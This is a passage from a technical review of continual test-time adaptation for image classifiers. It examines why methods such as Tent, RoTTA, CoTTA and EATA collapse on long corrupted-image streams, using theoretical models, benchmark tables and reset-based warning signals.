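The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a real network. They ran RoTTA, which uses a class-balanced memory, through the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class clustered together. Over the run, a few classes made up a growing share of the predictions, much as class 0 did in the simulation.

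In the last pass, the network labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles. CIFAR-10's six animal classes had merged into one, and its four vehicle classes into another.

RoTTA's collapse was not quite complete. Its error in the last pass was 70.3%, so it still classified nearly 30% of the images correctly. It must have been using at least three of the ten labels, because the classes are equally common and a classifier that used only two could be right on at most 20% of the images.

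Before any adaptation, Hoang and colleagues computed the average cosine similarity between the source model's feature vectors for each pair of classes. They found that classes with more similar features were more likely to merge. They treat high feature similarity as the counterpart of a small gap between μ_0 and μ_1, and conclude that one can predict, to some extent, which classes will merge.

This is useful evidence about what a collapsed model looks like, and it is consistent with one class's estimate spreading over its neighbours. But it is a weak test of the theory. Most classifiers confuse deer with horses more often than with ships, even when they never adapt, so nearly any account of growing errors would predict that animals merge with animals. The theory also doesn't explain why "deer" dominates instead of "horse" or "dog". In the two-class model, class 0 dominates because the researchers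 flip labels in its favour.

The absorbing class can also depend on the corruption, as it did when entropy minimization led a model to label foggy photographs "geyser". Similarity between classes would not have predicted that. RoTTA's stream mixed 15 corruptions over many passes, which may have averaged out each one's influence and left similarity between classes as the main pattern.

### Limits of the theory

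The most serious limit is that the researchers choose the theorem's error sequence, ε, and the classifier's parameters have no effect on it. If someone froze the estimates at their true values and set ε to 0.5, every label would be "car", and the model would have collapsed by the paper's definition even though its parameters were perfect.

For the same reason, the theorem cannot properly explain why remedies work. Hoang and colleagues argue that penalties on distance from the source weights help because they limit the divergence that the theorem describes. In the model, such a penalty would keep μ̂_0 closer to μ_0, but the imposed labels would be just as wrong. A fixed penalty of this kind had little effect in their experiments on CIFAR-10-C, where average error was 42.6% without it and 42.0% or 43.3% with it, depending on its strength.

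The assumption that mislabelled trucks are typical trucks also matters, because it changes the direction in which the estimated car mean first moves. A classifier with a boundary at 1 labels the trucks with the lowest values as cars and the cars with the highest values as trucks. Since 16% of the inputs labelled "car" are trucks, the average of those inputs should be 0.32 by the proofs' formula, but it is actually −0.17. Mistakes at the boundary thus push the estimated car mean away from the trucks at first, and only mistakes farther out, such as random flips, pull it towards them. Severe corruption may well produce these farther mistakes in a real network, where an image of a truck can land deep inside the region for cars, but the theory assumes them without showing that they occur.

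The stream also contains no distribution shift. The class shares, means and variances never change, and the classifier starts with the right answer, so it can only get worse. This makes the model a poor guide to cases where adaptation first corrects errors and later causes them. Lim and colleagues note the difficulty of telling a collapse from a stream that really is skewed. That difficulty doesn't arise in the Gaussian model because the class shares are constant, so any rise in p̂_0 must be an error.

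The model has two classes on one axis, so the estimate for one class can drift only towards the other or away from it. But a network's features can move in thousands of directions, some of which leave every label unchanged. The theorem also covers only the loss of class 1, so it doesn't describe errors in both directions that partly cancel out.

### Whether collapse is unavoidable

In the model, collapse is unavoidable if the error rate ε rises to p_1, whatever the starting point and for any positive update rate. Lemma 2 gives the curve the classifier ends with. But this condition is equivalent to collapse itself, and the theory doesn't show that self-training must meet it. If ε stays constant below p_1, the same equations predict a permanent error of limited size.

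The proofs also don't support the claim that a collapsed model can never recover. Hoang and colleagues write that resetting all the parameters is the only remedy. But in the numerical case, the collapsed car curve is N(1, 2), and the proofs assume that the truck curve is still N(2, 1). The truck curve is higher for every x between about 1.16 and 4.84. If the flips stopped, the classifier would immediately label 80% of the trucks correctly and 12% of the cars wrongly, and its estimate of the car mean would start to move back. In this model, collapse lasts only as long as something keeps overriding the labels. Real networks can be harder to rescue because of a separate mechanism, the vanishing entropy gradient.

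*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (September 2026) puts the theorem among results that hold only under specific objectives and update rules, and finds no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation in existing theory. It also cites another Gaussian analysis in which the outcome depends on the type of pseudo-label.

Errors don't always build up in experiments either. In the 256-batch stream on which Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse, Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions. Its accuracy on motion blur barely changed. But the stream was much shorter than 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, which have about 47,000 batches, so a slower drift could have gone unnoticed.

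## Other mathematical models of repeated self-training

In other models of self-training, unlike in the Gaussian mixture model, the errors arise from the training itself, and some of these models include a distribution shift. A few predict that a classifier loses accuracy by training on its own outputs, while others predict that it corrects its mistakes.

### A classifier with two trainable numbers

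In the appendix of their 2023 RDumb paper, Press and colleagues reduced Tent to a problem in the plane. Two equally common classes have their centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, the variance is 1 along the line between the centres and 0.03 across it. A rotation by 45 degrees then makes both coordinates equally informative about the class. The classifier is a batch-normalization layer followed by a linear layer with one output:

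z = w₁γ₁x̂₁ + w₂γ₂x̂₂

Training on clean, labelled points sets the weights w₁ and w₂. Tent then adjusts only the scale parameters γ₁ and γ₂. Their ratio determines the angle of the decision boundary, and their size determines the classifier's confidence.

The shift rotates the classes by 20 degrees and adds Gaussian noise. The noise has a variance of 0.25 along the class direction and a larger variance in a direction nearly perpendicular to it. Press and colleagues set the larger variance to 4 in one run and 25 in the other, and kept everything else the same. Each run took 60,000 Tent steps on a single batch of 300,000 points.

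With a variance of 4, the boundary turned to an angle with high accuracy and stayed there. With a variance of 25, it turned past the accurate angle and ended at one with low entropy and low accuracy. Entropy falls when scores are large, and scores can be large in any direction in which the inputs are widely spread, even if the spread is only noise.

The paper gives no formula for the noise level at which this happens. Simply comparing variances doesn't work, because 4 already exceeds the total variance of about 2.25 along the class direction. Batch normalization rescales the inputs, which changes the comparison. The paper has only two runs and no stability proof, so the plateau could also be a drift too slow to show within 60,000 steps.

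The classifier fails by rotating its boundary, and it can fall to chance while still predicting both classes equally often. The layer has no shift parameter, the output has no offset and the data are symmetric about the origin, so every possible boundary puts half of the inputs on each side. An alarm based on the predicted class distribution would therefore miss the failure. Of the two shortcuts that Chen and colleagues describe, this classifier can inflate its scores but can't give every input the same label.

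In the toy model, the adapted parameters keep growing as entropy falls. Press and colleagues found the same growth in a ResNet-50 adapted on their CCC-Medium stream with ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on weight changes. The weights grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning.

Press and colleagues report mixed benchmark results for weight regularization, though they conclude that it is not enough to prevent collapse. On CCC-Medium, the ResNet-50 reached 35.4% accuracy with EATA's penalty and 1.1% without it, compared with 17.3% for the source model. On a vision transformer, however, EATA reached only 38.5%, below the source model's 42.0%, and doubling the penalty lowered accuracy to 16.5%. The penalty may be able to help, even though weight size is a poor signal, because it applies to the distance from the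 source weights, which also changes when a boundary turns without its weights growing.

### Denoising and forgetting in linear regression

In February 2026, Wu and colleagues published an analysis of repeated self-training in linear regression, with formulas for the error. Each label is a number, y = x · b + noise, where b holds the true coefficients and the noise has variance σ². The first model trains on n examples with p features each, where n is smaller than p. Many sets of coefficients therefore fit the labels exactly, and training selects the smallest. In every later round, the current model labels n new inputs, and a new model is trained from scratch to fit those labels.

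The new coefficients are

b̂_t = P_t b̂_{t−1}

where P_t is the projection onto the directions that the n new inputs span. The new model loses whatever the old one had learned about the remaining directions. If n is at least p, no directions remain and the model never changes, much as a classifier gets a zero gradient from its own unchanged soft labels.

Each projection removes some noise and some signal. Self-training helps while it removes more noise, which can happen if the inputs vary most in the direction that matters. In the paper's simplest case, the inputs have variance s in one direction and 1 in all others, and the true coefficients lie along the strong direction with length r. Let τ = p/n − 1. For large p and n, a fraction s/(s + τ) of the true signal survives each fit. The systematic error, which comes from the lost signal, is

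B_t = r²s (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²

The exponent is t + 1 because the first fit also loses some signal. The remaining error is random and follows

V_t = V_{t−1}/(1 + τ) + τr² s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2)

starting from V_0 = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)². The first term is the old noise, which shrinks every round. The second is new error that depends on which inputs the round happens to draw. The risk, or expected squared error on a new input, is the sum B_t + V_t.

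The table gives these values for s = 25, τ = 1, r = 1 and σ² = 1, so there are twice as many features as examples. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Rounds of self-training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 3.07 | 25 |
| Random error | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Risk | 1.07 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 3.11 | 25 |

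The risk is U-shaped in the number of rounds and is lowest after two. After five rounds, the model is worse than before any self-training. In the limit it predicts zero for every input, which gives a risk of 25.

The best stopping time depends on how noisy the first labels were. With σ² = 4, the same formulas show that the risk is lowest after three rounds. With σ² = 0.1, the first round raises the risk from 0.17 to 0.24, so the model should not self-train. The U-shape also requires the inputs to vary more in some directions than in others. If the variances are all equal, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the risk either rises throughout or falls throughout.

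When the signal lies in several directions, its coefficients shrink faster in directions with lower variance, so useful low-variance features disappear early. With τ = 1, the first fit and two rounds of self-training leave 89% of a coefficient in a direction with variance 25, but only 30% of one in a direction with variance 2.

Wu and colleagues found a similar curve in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-50 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after corrupting 40% of the labels, then trained four successors from scratch, each on fresh images labelled by its predecessor. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the error fell in every round.

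These results apply more directly to a system that periodically trains a replacement model than to Tent or CoTTA, which update existing weights. In the regression model, an update that started from the current coefficients would change nothing, because those coefficients already fit the labels they generated with zero loss. The forgetting comes from fitting each new model from scratch with too few examples.

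The first model's label noise is also random, whereas distribution shift often causes systematic mistakes. The fraction s/(s + τ) depends on how much the inputs vary in a direction, not on whether the coefficient there is correct, so a systematic mistake in a direction where the inputs vary a lot would last as long as a true signal. The paper's method for estimating the best stopping time uses the original labelled examples, which aren't available during test-time adaptation.

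### When self-distillation ends at chance

In self-distillation, a model trains repeatedly on the same inputs, each time using the previous model's predictions as labels. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) calculated the result of this process for a linear classifier. Their data are M points in N dimensions, with α = M/N. The two class centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 1 from it. Each class has variance Δ in every direction, and a fraction θ of the initial labels is wrong.

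For equally common classes, squared-error loss, extremely strong regularization and endlessly many stages, the error rate tends to

- 0.5, or chance, if α < Δ²
- H(√((α − Δ²) / (Δ(α + Δ)))) if α ≥ Δ²

where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. When Δ is 1, the classifier therefore needs more data points than dimensions to end up better than chance.

A short calculation, not from the paper, suggests why the boundary lies there. Under very strong regularization, the first classifier's weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label. At the next stage, the labels are the classifier's own scores, so

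w_t ∝ Σ_i (w_{t−1} · x_i) x_i

Repeating this step is called power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction in which data vary most. That direction is close to the line between the class centres when there is plenty of data, but with too little, chance variation in some other direction can be larger. Random-matrix theory shows that the threshold between these cases is α = Δ² and gives the same limiting error as the paper.

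This is also why θ does not appear in the result. After infinitely many stages, the original labels affect only which class name each side of the boundary gets. The table applies the paper's formulas to Δ = 1, where the lowest possible error is 15.9%.

| Error rate (%) | α = 0.5 | α = 4 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-distillation, 10% of labels wrong | 31.1 | 19.8 | 16.8 |
| Before self-distillation, 30% of labels wrong | 39.3 | 26.6 | 19.1 |
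| After endlessly many stages | 50.0 | 21.9 | 17.1 |

Above the boundary, repeating self-distillation indefinitely helps if the initial labels were poor and hurts slightly if they were good. Below it, the classifier loses everything it learned from the labels.

Stopping early avoids much of the damage. In one example below the boundary (α = 1, Δ = 1.2, 30% wrong labels), the signal the classifier extracted peaked within the first few stages, while its uncertainty kept rising. Stopping at the peak gave nearly the same error as tuning all the settings at every stage. With tuned settings and α above about 10, three stages nearly matched training on correct labels, even with 40% of the initial labels wrong.

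Takanami and colleagues also found that class skew can grow without any distribution shift. When one class is more common, the classifier needs an offset, or bias term, as well as weights. Regularization shrinks the weights but not the offset, so the offset can come to dominate the scores and push most inputs into one class. Fixing the offset at its first-stage value reduced the problem.

Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and they call its results non-rigorous. Simulations closely match these results, and the power-iteration argument independently supports the boundary. The larger difficulty in applying the result is that the model reuses a fixed set of inputs, whereas a live classifier keeps receiving new ones. The closest experimental counterpart is a test stream that repeats the same images many times.

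### Self-training through a gradual shift

Kumar and colleagues studied a shift that arrives in T small steps. At each step, the current linear classifier assigns hard labels to new data, and a new linear classifier is trained on that labeled data. Its weight vector can have length at most R, which favors classifiers that keep points at least 1/R from the boundary. They assumed that each class's points move by at most ρ between steps, where ρ is less than 1/R, that the proportion of data in each class stays fixed, and that at every step some linear classifier has a low loss.

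If all points start at least 1/R from the boundary on the correct side, none can cross it in one step, so the classifier labels every point correctly. With unlimited data, the new classifier then restores the margin, and this can repeat indefinitely without errors. A source model that never adapts can be wrong about every point after two steps, and self-training only on the final data may not help.

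The guarantee is much weaker if the source model makes mistakes. With an initial loss of α₀, and leaving out the error from limited data, the loss after T steps is at most

(2/(1 − ρR))^(T+1) α₀

Here α₀ is a loss, unrelated to the ratio α in self-distillation. If ρR is 0.2, the multiplier is 2.5. An initial loss of 1% could then grow to 6% after one step and 39% after three. After five steps the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the loss.

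Kumar and colleagues showed that loss can grow exponentially. They constructed a sequence of data distributions in which the lower bound on the loss doubles every two steps, even with unlimited data and a good classifier available at each step. Starting from 1%, the loss would reach at least 50% within 14 steps. If the data stayed the same, 14 rounds of self-training could raise it to at most 15%.

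Later work replaced the exponential bound. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, and He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound in which the errors add up instead of multiplying:

ε_0 + O(TD + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT))

Here ε_0 is the source model's loss on the original data, D is the average distance between successive distributions, n is the number of unlabelled inputs per step, and O and Õ omit constants and slowly growing factors. The result is compatible with the doubling example because, when each shift is nearly as large as the margin, TD quickly becomes so large that the bound no longer limits the loss.

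The new bound limits the harm from self-training but doesn't show that self-training helps. Its proof uses a lemma showing that when the data change, the loss of any sufficiently smooth classifier, adapted or not, can rise by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions. The lemma therefore gives a bound of ε_0 + O(TD) for the unadapted source model, without the new bound's terms for limited data.

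If a road camera faces the same conditions at noon today as at noon yesterday, the source model's loss returns to its old value. But TD includes all the changes through dusk, night and dawn, so the bound for self-training gets weaker every day. The weaker bound allows for the kind of accumulated error that experimenters see on repeating streams, but it doesn't prove that such error must occur.

Kumar and colleagues obtained a stronger result for Gaussian classes with the same variance in every direction. They assumed that unlabelled data are unlimited, the class centres move slowly compared with the distance between them, and the first classifier is already close to the best one. Under these assumptions, if every update finds the best solution near the previous weights, the classifier becomes optimal at each step, so small initial errors disappear instead of growing. They did not prove that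 ordinary self-training would find that solution.

Their experiment with rotated digits shows how much the intermediate steps can matter. The table compares several ways of using the unlabelled images.

| Unlabelled images used for self-training | Accuracy on the most rotated digits |
|---|---|
| None (source model) | 31.9% |
| Only the most rotated digits | 33.0% |
| All angles together | 38.0% |
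| All angles in order | 87.9% |

In a further test, the researchers replaced the intermediate angles with a slowly changing mixture of nearly upright and fully rotated digits, and accuracy was only 33.5%. Self-training needs each image to be similar to ones that the classifier can already label, so a slow change in the mixture isn't enough. Images from a camera at dusk may meet this condition, but those in a benchmark that switches abruptly from noise to blur probably don't.

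A classifier also needs regularization to keep a margin, even when data are plentiful. With 20,000 digits, accuracy after gradual self-training was 87.4% with regularization and 55.1% without it. An unregularized classifier can fit its own labels perfectly without moving its boundary.

### How neighbouring images can correct a label

Kang and Guo proved that an entropy-reducing step on one image's scores only widens the top class's lead. Any correction must therefore come through parameters that the image shares with other images.

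Wei, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, gave conditions under which other images do provide the correction. They treat two images as neighbours if slightly altered copies of them can be nearly the same. A class expands by a factor c if the neighbourhood of any sufficiently small group of its images contains at least c times as many images of that class as the group does. The student is trained to agree with the pseudo-labels and to give altered copies of an image the same label.

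For example, suppose a stream has 1,000 trucks, the classifier labels 100 of them "car", and c is 5. The neighbourhood of those 100 trucks contains at least 500 trucks, including at least 400 that the classifier labelled correctly. If the student repeats the 100 mistakes, it must either contradict the pseudo-labels of hundreds of neighbouring trucks by labelling them "car" too, or label altered copies inconsistently. If it corrects the mistakes, it disagrees with only 100 pseudo-labels, so the correct solution has the lower loss.

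The theorem requires c to be greater than 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong for less than a third of the images in each class. If a perfectly accurate classifier would also give altered copies of an image the same label, the student's error is at most 2/(c − 1) times the error of the pseudo-labels. With c = 5, a round of training therefore at least halves the error.

The limit of a third applies to each class separately, so a classifier with high overall accuracy can still exceed it. The source model at hospital 5 mislabelled at least 70% of the tumours, far outside the theorem's conditions. Most of a mislabelled tumour's neighbours could then be mislabelled too.

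The theorem also assumes that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* argues that distribution shift can merge the clusters of different classes before the first update. Enforcing consistency between neighbours would then spread labels across the true class boundary.

The theorem doesn't cover Tent, because Tent has no loss that rewards consistency between altered copies of an input. CoTTA's consistency loss is closer to what the theorem assumes, but the theorem describes the best solution to a single training problem, while CoTTA makes a long series of small updates with changing targets.

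### Assumptions behind success and failure

The Gaussian theorem of Kumar and colleagues and the toy model of Press and colleagues both have two Gaussian classes, a distribution shift and a classifier that learns from its own predictions. They reach opposite results mainly because the noise is distributed differently. In the theorem, the noise has the same variance in every direction, so the gap between the classes makes the total variance largest along the direction that separates them. In the toy model's failed run, the noise had a variance of 25 in a direction that carried almost no information about the class.

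Self-distillation also requires enough data. Its classes are round too, but in a small sample, chance variation can exceed the variation between classes. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming unlimited data. In the regression model, too, the coefficients that last longest are in the directions where the inputs vary most.

These models suggest that repeated self-training tends to favour the strongest patterns in the inputs, which improves a classifier when those patterns separate the classes. In a road camera's images, the strongest pattern might be the difference between day and night rather than between cars and trucks. The image classifiers that labelled sketches "envelope" and infographics "website" relied on a strong pattern that did not separate the classes, even before any adaptation.

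Several of the positive results also require the initial labels to be mostly right, and the expansion theorem requires this for every class. If such a condition isn't met, the guarantee no longer applies, but self-training can still succeed. As described earlier, Tent improved accuracy even when it adapted only on images that the source model had misclassified. Without labels, an operator can measure which features vary most, but not whether those features separate the classes.

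## Which conditions turn gradual drift into collapse

The same adaptation method can gain 25 points of accuracy in one experiment and end near chance in another. Stream length explains part of the difference, because a short test can end before a slow decline becomes visible.

### Stream length

The usual ImageNet-C stream has 750,000 images. Press and colleagues suspected that this was too short and built CCC (Continually Changing Corruptions), with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, and one fades as the other grows. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on more than 463 million corrupted images and chose combinations that kept accuracy near 34% for CCC-Easy, 17% for CCC-Medium and 2% for CCC-Hard.

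CCC-Medium is about as difficult as the ImageNet-C stream, and at its middle speed it changes about as fast. The two differ mainly in length, although CCC also blends its corruptions instead of switching abruptly between them.

| ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C stream | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New normalization statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
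| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| RDumb (ETA, reset every 1,000 updates) | 46.5 | 38.9 |

On the shorter stream, ETA looks like one of the best methods. The last row shows that its loss also works on the longer stream if regular resets erase the accumulated updates. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates, then declined more slowly than it had risen. On held-out corruptions, resetting every 2,000 updates was almost as good as resetting every 1,000 (46.4% against 46.7% accuracy), so the serious damage took far more than 200 updates to build up.

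The 1.1% figure also depends on the implementation. When Lim and colleagues reran ETA on CCC-Medium, it averaged 19.0%, slightly above the source model, with large differences between runs.

Hoang and colleagues repeated a class-ordered stream 20 times, as in the RoTTA run described earlier. The table also includes TRIBE, which adds the source model as a third network alongside a teacher and a student, and ROID, which keeps averaging the source weights into the adapted ones.

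| Error (%) | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 12 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (source model 43.5) | | | | | |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 38.2 | 54.1 | 57.5 | 70.3 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| ImageNet-C (source model 82.0) | | | | | |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
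| ROID | 62.7 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |

A slow decline can become abrupt. On ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error rose by about two points per visit for ten visits, then by 17 points in the next two. Extending the early trend would have predicted an error of about 83% on the twelfth visit, but it was 96.5%. RoTTA's error on ImageNet-C fell until the third visit, then climbed, and jumped from 82.7% to 95.1% between the seventh and eighth. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's performance fell below the source model's on the seventh visit.

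ROID's 73% error on CIFAR-10-C was already far above the source model's on the first visit and no higher on the last, so the failure did not accumulate. Wrong normalization statistics are a likely cause. Gong and colleagues measured a 73.4% error from fresh batch statistics alone on a clustered CIFAR-10-C stream, though with a different network. ImageNet-C has a hundred times as many classes, so its clustered batches probably contain a better mix of them. In tests by Lim and colleagues, clustering lowered ROID's accuracy on an ImageNet-C stream only from 48.6% to 48.3%.

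### Severity of the shift

The three CCC levels have the same length and set of speeds, so comparing them isolates severity fairly well. Lim and colleagues ran several methods on all three levels. The table below includes CMF, which extends ROID's weight averaging.

| ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
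| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |

EATA and CMF more than doubled the source model's accuracy on CCC-Medium but fell below it on CCC-Hard. The source model is so inaccurate that falling below it is, by itself, weak evidence of collapse. But when the researchers tracked ten arbitrarily chosen classes on CCC-Hard, ETA eventually stopped predicting any of them. The loss of accuracy is clearer with a vision transformer: CMF reached 51.5% on CCC-Medium, against 41.7% for the source model, but only 1.8% on CCC-Hard, against 14.8%.

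Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% for EATA on CCC-Hard with their own implementation, so severity doesn't determine the result by itself.

Adaptation also helps most under severe shifts. In the CIFAR-10-C tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, Tent's average gain over the source model grew from 4.0 points at severity 1 to 24.9 at severity 5. In the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. They restarted the model for each condition, so errors could build up over only 50 batches. Results from a test that short would favour adapting most aggressively in the conditions that are most dangerous on a long stream.

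### Learning rate

Sójka and colleagues multiplied the usual learning rates by 10 and 50 and ran each method for 20 passes, with shuffled batches of 64.

| Accuracy over 20 passes (%) | Usual rate | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (source model 56.5) | | | |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 83.6 | 80.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 | 80.6 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet-C (source model 18.0) | | | |
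| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

CoTTA had the best result on ImageNet-C at its usual update rate but fell to 4.1% at ten times that rate. RoTTA's result on CIFAR-10-C hardly changed at ten times its usual rate but collapsed at fifty times. In the Gaussian mixture model, the update rate affects only the speed of the drift, but in these networks a higher rate can also determine whether a method improves or fails over the same number of images.

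Lowering the rate can make a failing method outperform the source model. On the simulated drive described earlier, cutting CoTTA's rate to a hundredth of its usual value raised its score from 50.9 to 61.5, compared with 58.4 for the source model.

A very low learning rate can also keep a model stable only because the model learns almost nothing. Sójka and colleagues removed CoTTA's teacher and let the student train on its own outputs. At a rate of 0.0001, accuracy over 20 passes was 35.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 6.3% on ImageNet-C. At 0.000001, it was 79.2% and 31.9%, close to the 79.1% and 31.4% achieved by recomputing the normalization statistics without any training. At 0.00001, accuracy was about three points higher than with recomputed statistics alone on ImageNet-C, but eight points lower on CIFAR-10-C.

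An operator would have to find a safe rate without labels, and a rate that works well on one stream may sharply reduce accuracy on another. On repeated CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA reached 11.2% accuracy with the rate that was best for repeated ImageNet-C, compared with 75.8% with a rate chosen using labels from repeated CIFAR-10-C itself.

### Batch size

Smaller batches make normalization statistics noisier and also give the model more updates for the same number of images. Sójka and colleagues reduced the batch size from 64 images to 10 and lowered the learning rate in proportion, so the model made 6.4 times as many updates, each of them smaller.

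| Accuracy (%), batches of 64 → 10 | CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 20.1 → 39.0 | 11.1 → 4.7 | 1.2 → 0.7 |
| EATA | 61.6 → 73.6 | 43.3 → 36.4 | 36.3 → 29.7 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 → 23.8 | 52.8 → 3.8 | 8.3 → 17.3 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 → 82.5 | 13.2 → 24.4 | 1.1 → 1.1 |

Reducing the batch size doesn't consistently help or hurt. With smaller batches, CoTTA's accuracy fell sharply on ImageNet-C but doubled on CCC-Medium. The experiment changed the learning rate along with the batch size, so it can't show which caused each difference.

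Larger batches aren't always better on short runs either. Guha Majumdar and Saha tried batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six corruptions. With new statistics alone, accuracy rose with batch size, from 82.3% to 83.4% to 83.6%. Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%, then fell to 84.8%, perhaps because the largest batches gave it too few updates.

With one image per batch, chance plays an important part in whether a method collapses. *The Batch Size Can Be One* reports 100 runs of several recent methods on ImageNet-C fog, in which some methods collapsed in up to two thirds of the runs. Because the same method can collapse in one run and survive in another under the same kind of corruption, a single successful run is weak evidence that the method is safe.

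### Architecture

Press and colleagues ran EATA on nine networks. On CCC-Hard, its accuracy stayed above the source model's on all six convolutional networks but fell below it on all three vision transformers. The largest loss was on ViT-Base, from 22.0% to 8.6%.

However, transformers aren't necessarily less stable. Convolutional networks benefit from fresh batch statistics, which can keep them above their source models even if training adds nothing. ViT-Base could also use the same entropy loss safely with resets. On CCC-Medium, where EATA had lowered ViT-Base's accuracy, RDumb's resets raised it from 42.0% to 50.2%.

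The learning rate can explain much of an apparent difference between architectures. With a rate chosen for a single pass, RoTTA reduced a Swin transformer's accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C from 28.3% to 7.6%. When Sójka and colleagues used labels to choose a rate for the long stream, the model avoided collapse and reached 28.8%, only half a point above its accuracy without adaptation.

### Why 256 batches showed no collapse

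The 256-batch stream on which Guha Majumdar and Saha found no collapse cycled through six corruptions, changing every 32 batches.

Counting the updates reconciles their result with the failures on longer streams. Sójka and colleagues also ran Tent on a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10-C, with the same optimizer (Adam) and learning rate (0.001). The two source models were probably identical, since both were 56.5% accurate at the highest severity.

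| Tent on CIFAR-10-C | Updates | Tent's accuracy (%) | New statistics only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, first time | 32 | 74.4 | 72.5 |
| Gaussian noise, second time | 224 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| One pass through 15 corruptions | about 2,350 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| 20 passes | about 47,000 | 20.1 | 79.1 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the first two come from the 256-batch study and cover one corruption, while the others come from Sójka and colleagues and average over 15. But they suggest that training helps for the first few hundred updates, lowers average accuracy over the first few thousand, and does severe damage at some point between then and update 47,000. The 256-batch stream ended while training was still helping.

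A long stream isn't enough to cause collapse, though. Press and colleagues ran Tent on a CIFAR-10-C stream of 100 million images, more than 30 times as many as in those 20 passes, without collapse. The optimizer may explain the different results. Their main experiments used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025, whereas Adam rescales each parameter's gradient and can take much larger steps when gradients are small.

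### Warning signs without labels

An alarm is most useful before accuracy falls. Weight norms change too late for that, because in the ETA run described earlier they grew visibly only well after the collapse.

Average entropy falls both when adaptation is working and when the model is collapsing, so a low value is ambiguous. St-Aubin and Shelhamer (2026), in *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that a collapsing model looks more reliable when judged by confidence alone. SAR (Niu et al., 2023) restores the source parameters when average entropy falls too low. According to *The Batch Size Can Be One*, this reset never triggered in one case of failure but triggered about nine thousand times per run on continual streams.

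Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model when its entropy is unusually far from the recent average in either direction:

|H − μ| / σ > k

Here μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the entropy, and k is about 2.5. On CCC-Medium, the entropy trigger averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for resets every 1,000 updates. A second version, which resets after unusual changes in the predicted probabilities, averaged 43.8%. The entropy trigger's advantage was 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest and 0.5 when they changed slowest, so it may work mainly by detecting new conditions. For example, a sudden snowfall would raise entropy and trigger a reset even if the model were not collapsing.

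*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) measures how much erasing parts of an image changes the entropy, and resets the model when this sensitivity keeps rising. The resets occurred near spikes in sensitivity, when the error was already rising. The signal therefore indicates damage in progress, though it may still allow a reset before the worst damage occurs.

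Changed labels are hard to interpret too. Lim and colleagues estimate the size of the shift from the share of images on which the adapted and source models disagree. Tent had to change the labels of at least 24.9% of the images to achieve its 24.9-point gain at severity 5. A collapsing model also changes many labels, so without the true classes an operator can't tell corrections from new mistakes.

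PeTTA, the method of Hoang and colleagues, measures how far the features have moved. For each class y, it keeps a running mean μ̂ of the features of images that the model assigns to that class, and compares it with the source mean μ_0:

γ_y = 1 − exp(−(μ̂ − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (μ̂ − μ_0))

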